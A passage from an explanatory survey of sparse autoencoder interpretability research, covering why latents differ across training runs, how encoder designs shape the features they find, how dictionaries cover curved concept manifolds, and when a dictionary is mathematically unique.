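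They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance of the activations. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0), one latent pointing exactly along it needs a strength of 1. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a strength of about 0.83, also add up to (1, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as there is a latent to spare, and there are endless such pairs, so each seed learns a different one.

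Removing one latent of such a pair stops the cancellation and leaves a large error of 0.67 in the second coordinate. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each latent that lies outside the dominant direction, which caused 88 to 100% of the damage. These latents therefore rank as important largely because the SAE uses them to cancel one another.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, which has a strength of 1, while the pair's strengths add up to 1.67. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training had a similar effect. The penalty's tie-breaking is probably part of why L1 dictionaries are more stable in general. The French contract in the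 toy dictionary involved the same kind of tie.

The two studies are compatible. Latents of this kind make up about 1% of a dictionary, so the random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues switched off would have contained very few. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents were slightly more reproducible. But researchers who study only the highest-ranked latents by importance, as many do when tracing how a model computes something, may be looking mostly at latents that a different seed would not reproduce. Massive activations don't explain most of the instability, because after the correction two runs still shared only 44 to 68% of their latents overall.

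### The same region, divided differently

An unstable latent might represent nothing, or it might be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable latents, because those from different runs occupy roughly the same part of the activation space. They trained a simple classifier to tell unstable latents from the rest by their decoder directions, and it worked nearly as well on another run's dictionary as on the first.

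By their measure, the unstable latents spread over about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and an equal number of stable latents spread over about 620. The region the unstable latents occupy is reproducible, but it is still most of the space.

The researchers tested whether such a region could cause instability by building artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features could point in any direction, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane's location matched across runs better than chance. Any point in a plane is a combination of two directions, so many different sets of latents can describe the same points.

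Other causes probably contributed, even in the artificial case. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so any direction in a plane would match at least one of four latents spaced evenly around it. Since only a quarter of the latents reappeared, few of each run's latents probably lay squarely in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all of them. Concepts that a model represents along a curve may be another cause, since several sets of latents can cover a curve about equally well.

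### A network that has learned nothing

Many researchers judge latents by whether a person or a language model can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then described each latent from examples and was tested on whether it could use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

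In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Most of the latents from random networks fired on only one or a few tokens, and they didn't become more varied in later layers, whereas latents from trained models do. A random network still receives the same vector every time a token appears, so an SAE can learn to detect that token. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores dropped almost to chance.

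Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and also measured stability. Descriptions of latents from the random network could again score highly, but a far smaller share of those latents was stable than in the trained network, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. A latent can therefore have a convincing description without being reproducible, and stability distinguishes the trained network from the random one even though descriptions don't.

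### More training data

Training longer makes runs agree more, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still growing at the end, but at a slowing rate.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without learning the same features. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and used Paulo and Belrose's strict test to compare each with one trained on 500 million.

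| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

For Gemma with BatchTopK, dictionaries trained on the smallest training set preserved the model's predictions to within a percentage point of those trained on the largest. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve predictions almost equally well with hardly any latents in common by the strict test. They were still related, since even at 5 million activations the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for two thirds of the latents, but the directions were only loosely similar, with an average similarity of 0.45.

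These percentages may be higher than independent runs would give. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With many thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights, so both runs probably used the same seed.

### Making runs agree

SAEs trained from the same random seed can learn similar dictionaries for reasons unrelated to the model. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma 2 collection. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

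The same problem affects the best-known remedy for instability. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes restricting each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations, to keep latents from drifting into empty parts of the space. This made dictionaries more stable in tests on image models. But Brzozowski and Chung point out that the method begins by clustering the activations and using the cluster centres as the initial decoder directions. Every run gets the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins.

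Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the archetypal restriction from that of a shared starting point on Pythia 160M. The distance between two runs (one minus the average similarity of matched latents) was 0.200 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.170 for archetypal ones. When they started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres, without the restriction, the distance fell to 0.112. In another test, they gave each archetypal run its own random start, and after 50 million tokens these runs were about 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs. The restriction therefore seems to slow agreement between runs, at least in this one layer with these settings.

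They propose judging a method by whether runs that start far apart move closer together during training, which they call stabilisation. Agreement at the end is weak evidence for the method if the runs were already similar at the start.

Other remedies change the training itself. Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of exactly 1. When the input is a latent's own decoder vector, that latent then activates with a strength of 1, apart from any offset. This constraint left almost no dead latents and made runs with different seeds more alike. It also improved reconstruction in most of the settings tested.

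Jedryszek and Crook instead penalised large weights in TopK SAEs on a very small Pythia model. The share of surviving latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving roughly 1,700 out of 16,384. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

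Pooling latents from many runs can reduce instability without changing the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues collected such a pool, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After a little extra training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But some of the selected latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, apparently because some directions that lower the reconstruction loss don't appear in other runs.

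### Agreement and truth

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should use agreement between runs as a stand-in for accuracy, since nobody can check a language model's latents against a list of true features. Their results on artificial data, where the true features are known, support this. When the dictionary was the right size, TopK SAEs agreed closely with one another and matched the true features with a score of 0.97. When it was the wrong size, both kinds of agreement fell, and the runs matched one another less well than they matched the true features.

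But in the basic version of these data, each activation combined features chosen at random, with no hierarchy and no features that tended to occur together. When features do depend on one another, as in absorption and hedging, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one, and training then pushes every seed towards the same mistake. With nine latents and an L1 penalty, each run on the coloured shapes would learn the same nine combinations, so the runs could agree perfectly on a dictionary that contains none of the six features.

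High agreement between runs may mean only that the training objective strongly favors one set of features, so stability is a poor way to choose between types of SAE. An L1 penalty makes runs agree by breaking ties between equally accurate sets of features, but it also rewards merging "blue" and "square" into one feature. It would do both whether or not the model itself used the favored set.

The random-network experiment rules out the most sceptical version of this argument, that agreement comes only from the SAE's objective and the training text. SAEs on the random GPT-2 agreed far less than those on the trained one, even though both used the same objective and settings. Stable latents therefore depend on structure that the model acquired in training, although that structure might be a common combination of features rather than a single feature.

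Failure to reappear is also weak evidence against a latent being real. The latent for Supreme Court citations may represent something real that is too rare for every run to include, and an unstable latent in a crowded region may be one of several fair descriptions. More runs of the same SAE can't distinguish a true feature from a mistake that every run makes. Comparing SAEs with different objectives can expose some of these mistakes, because a bias built into one objective may be absent from another.

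## How do a dictionary's assumptions shape what it finds?

SAEs of different types can learn different latents from the same activations, and more training doesn't remove the difference, because each type can isolate concepts only when they are arranged in certain ways. All the common types also describe an activation as a sum of separate directions, which fits some concepts poorly. Temperatures, for example, may lie along a curve, and an SAE can cover a curve with four latents or four hundred.

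### What each encoder can separate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE's encoder as a projection. The encoder computes a score for every latent, then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted lists have no negative numbers. For TopK, they must also have at most k numbers above zero. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, which determines whether each latent fires. If the scores are (2, −1, 0.5), ReLU gives (2, 0, 0.5), while TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 both give (2, 0, 0).

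A sparse autoencoder's activation function determines the region of activation space in which each latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a cutoff, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires when its weighted sum is among the k highest. Without offsets, doubling an activation doubles every latent's sum and doesn't change the ranking, so only the activation's direction matters, and the region is a cone, or several cones, with the tip at the origin.

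A latent represents a concept cleanly only if its region contains exactly the activations that have the concept. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK assumes that each concept has its own range of directions and that every input needs the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on two-dimensional data with six clusters of points, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at distances that alternated between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner ones inside it, so a straight line can't separate an inner cluster from all three outer ones. For an outer cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1. For an inner cluster, they scored no more than 0.5, which is what a latent gets if it fires on the whole cluster and on two others of the same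 size. TopK scored about the same on both kinds of cluster, but not very high on either.

This kind of crowding is easy to arrange in two dimensions. Thousands of dimensions leave far more room for a flat boundary, so the test shows a limit of ReLU but not how often that limit matters in a language model.

The second test used five clusters with about the same total variance, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them at most settings. With TopK, a value of k that suits a simple concept reconstructs a complex one badly, while a value that suits the complex one leaves spare latents on simple inputs, which TopK can use in arbitrary ways, as it does with massive activations. BatchTopK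 loosens this limit, but the researchers didn't test it.

They also built a new type of SAE called SpaDE to avoid both limits. Each SpaDE latent has a reference point in activation space, and it fires more strongly the closer an activation is to that point. The strengths must add up to 1, so one latent can fire more strongly only if others fire more weakly, but any number of them can be active. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters.

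The researchers then compared the four types on two trained networks. One was a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Some SpaDE latents matched the grammar's parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. The other was DINOv2, an image model. SpaDE had the best-matching latent for each of the ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as gas pumps.

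These results are harder to interpret than those on artificial clusters. A dictionary with a separate latent for each noun would score badly on "noun" even if it described the network well, so a low score could come from splitting rather than a flat boundary. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and the tests used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a language model usually has several concepts present at once.

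Reference points work badly for concepts that add together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that each point then represents a whole combination. In the coloured-shapes example, SpaDE could have a reference point for blue squares but none for blue alone. When they trained SpaDE on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, while the ordinary SAEs all explained at least 84%. None of these designs suits every arrangement, so a concept's absence from one type of dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

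### Concepts that lie on a curve

A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved shape along which a model represents the values of a concept. The best-known example is the days-of-the-week circle that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports in language models. A circle occupies two dimensions, but a single number, the angle, specifies any point on it.

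Bhalla and colleagues looked for other concept manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and recorded the activation at the last token. They plotted the activations along the few directions in which they varied most. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

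A smooth plot is weak evidence on its own, because sentences that differ in one quantity would trace a smooth line in any network that responds gradually to that quantity. The researchers therefore tested whether the curves affect what the model does. They averaged the activations for each range of values, then shifted one sentence's activation in small steps from each average to the next. For temperature, they followed the sentence with "which is" and measured the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the curve, and so did the model's answers about colours and days. The model therefore uses the information in the curves.

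A model needn't use a curve as a single unit, however. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a very small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The vectors for the numbers 1 to 1,000 formed a curve stretched out along one direction. They replaced the part of one number's vector along that direction with that of a larger number. At 40% of the positions tested, the model then continued to treat the altered number as the largest after a larger one had appeared, but it almost never reported the wrong number's name. When they replaced everything except that part, the model reported the other number at 92% of positions, while its comparisons hardly changed. The model used one straight direction to compare numbers and the rest of the curve to tell them apart. This shows that a model can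 use different parts of a curve for different tasks, but not that large models generally do.

### Dividing a circle

A circle is simple enough to work out exactly how an SAE could cover a curve. Suppose a concept's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The dictionary has n directions spaced evenly around the same circle, and only one latent may fire at each point. The latent with the nearest direction fires. If the point is at an angle θ from that direction, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The largest possible angle is half the gap between two neighbours, or π/n, so the mean squared error is

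(n/2π) ∫ sin² θ dθ, from −π/n to π/n, = 1/2 − n sin(2π/n)/(4π)

| Latents | Gap between neighbours | Similarity of neighbours | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| 48 | 7.5° | 0.99 | 0.001 |

Each doubling of the number of latents that cover hue reduces the error to roughly a quarter, but the error never reaches zero, so splitting never has to stop. The narrower latents don't match parts of the concept more accurately, because a continuous circle has no parts. Days of the week, taken by themselves, would instead give a natural stopping point at seven latents.

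Rotating every direction around the circle by the same angle produces a different dictionary with exactly the same error. The training objective has the same value for every rotation, so the random seed determines which one a run learns. Splitting and seed dependence both occur here because the circle has no natural divisions.

But the usual tests for shared latents would miss this disagreement. Suppose two runs each learn eight latents, and one set is rotated by 22.5 degrees relative to the other. Each latent then covers half the range of one latent in the other run and half that of the next. But its similarity to both is 0.92, so researchers using a threshold of 0.7 would count all eight as shared. Latents with no close match need another explanation, such as concepts that vary in more dimensions, where the directions two runs learn can lie further apart.

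The result also depends on the sparsity rule. If two latents may fire at once, four latents pointing right, left, up and down are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly. Two would not be enough, since a latent can't have a negative strength. The strengths of the four add up to 1.27 on average, compared with about 1 when many narrow latents are used one at a time. An L1 penalty therefore still favours dividing the circle more finely, but with λ = 0.1 this lowers the total loss by at most about 0.03 per point.

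### Common curves and rare features

Any latent that an SAE uses to divide a circle more finely is unavailable for a rare feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this trade-off. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and with nᵢ latents assigned to it, its loss is Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training then amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ that minimise

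total loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

while the nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, which rules out absorption.

If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the N most common features, much as Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet. A curve is different because its loss can continue to fall as it gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues suppose that it falls as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the feature ranked i falls as i^(−(1+α)). There are two regimes:

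- If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per latent shrinks towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as large finds only about 160 times as many features. A single curve can cause this shortfall. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were either on or off. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the curve.

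A circle wouldn't have this effect under the one-latent rule, because its error falls with the square of n, so β is 2. Going from 24 latents to 25 reduces the error by only about 0.0004. Using that latent for a missing feature of strength 1 would reduce the total error more, unless the circle appeared more than about 2,200 times as often as the feature. Shapes with more dimensions are a greater risk. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions and measured a β of about 0.05, with the loss still falling at 10,000 latents.

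All the points on those spheres were equally far from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature were stronger on some inputs than on others, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had learned about two latents per dimension, one positive and one negative for each axis. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a high cutoff to respond to only a narrow stretch, and a cutoff that works at one strength is wrong at another. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and this result is their best argument that curves don't dominate real dictionaries.

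The experiments tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK latent responds to direction, not strength, so a TopK SAE could in principle keep dividing a circle more finely even when the strength varies. Whether splitting stops may therefore depend on the type of SAE as well as the shape of the concept.

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues put α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least active latents in Google's Gemma dictionaries. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their model the slope equals −(1 + α). That would make α negative over the range they measured, in which case curves wouldn't crowd out other features. Latents also may not correspond one-to-one with features, so neither estimate of α is reliable.

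Decoder directions give more direct evidence. If an SAE used a great many latents on one low-dimensional curve, those latents would have nearly identical neighbours, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries do. In one dictionary, whenever a latent had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, that neighbour was dead. Nearly identical neighbours were more common in SAEs trained on an image model, but these could be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. The runaway case therefore seems unlikely in the language dictionaries examined, though latents could still divide curves on a smaller scale.

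### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent curves in practice. They distinguish three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents fires at every point on the curve, and their changing strengths show the position.
- **Shattering:** each latent fires on its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping stretches, several fire at each point, and no small group covers the whole curve.

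Shattering and dilution are two forms of tiling, in which each latent covers part of a concept manifold. The one-latent covering of the circle is shattering, and the four-latent covering in which two can fire at once is close to capture.

The researchers first used artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying k, the number of latents active at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was near 4. When k was too low, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when it was too high, several redundant latents fired at each point. The analyst's choice of k can therefore make the same shapes look like compact groups or scattered fragments.

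None of the five common types of SAE trained for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, captured the curves compactly. The researchers added latents one at a time and measured how much of each curve the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the excess is unavoidable, because the researchers expected two latents to be enough for a circle, but a circle that surrounds the origin needs more when latents can't have negative strengths.

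Individual latents responded to limited ranges of values. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in the same digit, while others carried information about the decade. An SAE can therefore divide a concept according to how people write it, not just into consecutive ranges. For days of the week, the shape of the regions also depended on the type of SAE. L1 dictionaries divided the space with flat boundaries and TopK dictionaries divided it by angle, as Hindupur and colleagues' 2025 analysis of encoders predicts.

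Bhalla and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different types. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the dictionaries arranged the points on any one curve in much the same way. They conclude that SAEs recover similar shapes for a concept even when their latents differ. The result is useful but unsurprising, because dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations well must preserve most of the activations' geometry.

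### Finding the latents that belong together

If many latents share one curve, researchers need a way to recognise the group. Cosine similarity is a poor guide, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores the strengths and considers only whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1). The probability of a pattern s is proportional to

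exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j are linked after controlling for all the others. Links are positive between latents that capture a curve, because they fire together, and negative between latents that shatter it, because they tend not to fire together. Both kinds of link are strong, so an algorithm can use them to group the latents. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links, which makes the groups harder to find.

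On the artificial data, the method recovered groups that matched the known shapes. For Llama, the researchers compared five measures in a small test of nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three concepts best, while cosine similarity failed. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers hadn't looked for, about the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because it depends on how well the SAE had divided the curves.

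Another approach is to change what an SAE is built to find. *Structuring Sparsity* describes SAEs whose entries are blocks of several directions. The sparsity rule limits how many blocks are active, but the strengths within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. On artificial sums of curved shapes, these SAEs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data matched the assumption built into the blocks, so these results show how well the SAEs work when that assumption holds.

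The method also gave a new description of the curve neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had long known that separate neurons respond to curved edges at different orientations. The block SAE showed that these neurons all read from one continuous shape. Rotating the directions inside a block and adjusting the strengths to match leaves every reconstruction the same, so the paper treats the whole block as the unit and doesn't interpret its individual directions. This removes the arbitrary choice of rotation, but the analyst still has to choose how many dimensions a block has.

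Finding a curve in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model's basic features are single directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that correlated features with one direction each can produce a curve. In its example, the strengths of 12 month-related latents are enough to arrange the days of the year along a curve. But the same pattern would appear if the curve were itself a basic feature and each latent covered part of it.

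## When would the set of features be unique?

SAE dictionaries change with size, seed and design, but mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions only one dictionary can fit the data. If a language model met those conditions, it would have one true set of features, and disagreements between SAEs would be errors.

A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary explains the same data equally well, except by reordering its directions or rescaling them, such as by doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a decomposition essentially unique if it can be changed only in these two ways. An SAE's directions usually have length 1 and its strengths can't be negative, so only their order can change.

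### The classical theorems

Suppose each activation x is exactly a sparse sum, x = Aa, where the columns of A are m directions in n dimensions and at most k of the strengths in a are non-zero. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) work out when the activations alone determine both A and a.

The dictionary has to satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different k-sparse lists of strengths never give the same activation:

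A a₁ = A a₂ implies a₁ = a₂

This holds exactly when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The toy dictionary of French (1, 0), formal (0, 1) and legal (0.6, 0.8) meets this condition for k = 1, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2, because French at strength 2 plus legal at strength 1 gives the same vector, (2.6, 0.8), as French at strength 2.6 plus formal at strength 0.8. The condition requires at least 2k dimensions, so GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would allow at most 384 features active at once. Random directions almost always meet it once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

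The data also have to be rich enough, with every combination of k directions appearing in enough different proportions. If so, and if another dictionary B of the same size rebuilds every activation with k-sparse strengths b, then

A = BPD and b = PDa

where P only reorders the directions and D only rescales them.

The proof is simple for k = 1. Each activation is a multiple of one direction in A, and B must have a direction along the same line. Two directions in A can't share one in B, since they would then be parallel, so the directions match one to one. For k = 2, each pair of directions in A spans a plane. With enough activations in that plane, some pair from B must account for at least two of them, so it spans the same plane. The French-legal plane and the French-formal plane meet only along the French line, and so do the matching planes from B. These intersections therefore identify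 the individual directions.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved a similar result in 2006, but they also assumed that the competing dictionary satisfied the spark condition and that its strengths were suitably varied. Hillar and Sommer dropped those assumptions. Under their theorem, any method that reconstructs the data with few enough active directions has found the original ones. Garfinkle and Hillar extended this work to noisy signals in 2019.

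Uniqueness follows with probability one if there are k + 1 random activations from each combination of k directions. For a dictionary of m directions, that takes (k + 1) × C(m, k) activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m. For 10 directions and k = 2, that is 3 × 45 = 135 activations. For 16,384 directions and k = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to sample. This much data is sufficient but not necessary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that on the order of n log n activations are enough in n dimensions when the dictionary is a basis, with one direction per dimension, and the strengths are random. SAE dictionaries have many more directions than dimensions, so this result does not cover them.

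These theorems also compare only dictionaries with the same size and the same limit on active directions, and feature splitting changes both. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes has more directions than the six-latent one and uses fewer at a time, so the theorems don't rule it out.

### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, extends uniqueness to dictionaries of different sizes. The theory starts from a postulate: a model's representation of any text x is exactly

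f(x) = Az(x)

where A contains M directions, called atoms, and at most K of the strengths in z(x) are above zero. The atoms must also satisfy a stricter form of the spark condition. For any list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the length of Av must be at least γ times the length of v, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This rules out near-duplicates as well as exact redundancy. With γ = 0.5, for instance, no two directions can have a cosine similarity above 0.75. It also means that, for K of 2 or more, a dictionary can't contain "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because the third is a sum of the first two.

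Peng and colleagues then consider any other well-behaved dictionary, with m directions and at most k active at a time, that describes every text exactly. They call it efficient if it meets one of three conditions:

- It has the same size and the same limit as the atoms (m = M and k = K).
- It has a lower limit (k < K).
- It has fewer directions and a limit less than twice as high (m < M and k < 2K).

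Theorem 1 states that, if the texts are rich enough, an efficient dictionary must be the atomic one with its entries reordered. No exact description can use fewer than K latents, and removing even one direction forces some text to need at least 2K. For K = 1, a dictionary with one direction fewer than there are atoms can't give every atom its own direction, so at least one atom needs two latents. For larger K, the proof links each atom to the latents that rebuild it and shows that, when k is below 2K, every atom can be matched with a different latent. AI produced the final proofs after the researchers proved restricted versions, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the results.

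Rich enough means that every set of K atoms occurs together, in proportions varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. The coloured shapes are not rich enough, because no shape is both red and green and every strength is 1, so one latent per combination is enough. If blue and square varied in strength independently, the nine-latent dictionary would no longer be exact.

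Nested concepts fail it as well, since no comma occurs without punctuation. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to the cases where splitting and absorption cause the most trouble. It also doesn't cover dictionaries with at least M directions that use more than K at a time, or smaller dictionaries that use 2K or more.

The postulate is an assumption, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take the theorem's strong conclusion as evidence against it, given how much SAEs differ in the features they find. Shi and colleagues note that recovering features with a sparse dictionary assumes that the features are linear, one-dimensional, confined to a single layer, and sparse enough for the chosen method to identify them. Real SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained, so no one has an exact description to which Theorem 1 would apply.

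### Which features should a small dictionary find?

The second theorem, which the paper calls the recovery principle, no longer requires an exact description. It applies to dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms and whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem assumes that each text has exactly K active atoms, that their strengths vary freely between 0 and 1, and that no atom is nearly always accompanied by another. The dictionary must still be well behaved, and its limit on active latents must equal K.

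Let pᵢ be the share of texts on which atom i is active, and let T(m), the tail mass, be the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m-th. A dictionary of size m is then certain to recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. Recovery means that some latent points almost the same way as the atom and fires on almost the same texts. Intuitively, everything beyond the m most common atoms is a source of error the dictionary can't avoid, and an atom is safe if missing it would be worse than that.

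Suppose there are infinitely many atoms, and the i-th is active on a fraction 0.6/i² of texts. The first is then active on 60% of texts, the tenth on 0.6% and the hundredth on 0.006%.

| Dictionary size | Tail mass | Atoms guaranteed if C = 1 | Atoms guaranteed if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 31 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 100 | 50 |

A dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to find ten times as many atoms. These are always the most common atoms, so a larger dictionary should add rarer features and keep the old ones instead of splitting them.

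The guarantee is much weaker than it looks in the table, because C grows very quickly with K. For K = 8, the constant in the published proof is above 10¹⁵ even under the most favourable assumptions. In this example, a dictionary would need over 10¹⁵ latents before the proof guaranteed even the most common atom. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is probably far from tight.

The tail may also be too heavy. In the Gemma dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues measured, firing rates fell more slowly than 1/i. If the frequencies of a million atoms fell as i to the power −0.7, the tail beyond the first 100,000 would add up to about 100 times the frequency of the most common atom. The condition would then fail for every atom, even with C = 1. This evidence is only suggestive, because latents may not correspond to atoms, but the theorem applies only if frequencies fall faster than 1/i.

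The simulations are more encouraging than the proof. Peng and colleagues built artificial 512-dimensional activations, each combining eight atoms from a list of 4,096, and trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on them. In one setting, k was also 8 and the i-th atom's frequency weight was proportional to i^−1.6. There, 94% to 96% of each dictionary's latents had a match in every larger dictionary, judged by when they fired. This share dropped when k was far too low.

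### Parents and children

Nested features violate the condition that no atom's presence guarantees another's, so they need a separate theorem. It covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough compared with the tail mass beyond the first m/3 families, the dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, and each latent fires on almost the same texts as its feature.

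The theorem promises the right firing patterns but not the right directions. If child j is active only when parent i is, then for any λ of zero or more,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Take a parent "animal" with direction (1, 0) and a child "bird" with direction (0, 1). A text about a bird has both at strength 1, so its activation is (1, 1). With λ = 0.5, the animal latent fires at 1.5 and the bird direction becomes (−0.5, 1):

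1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, 1)

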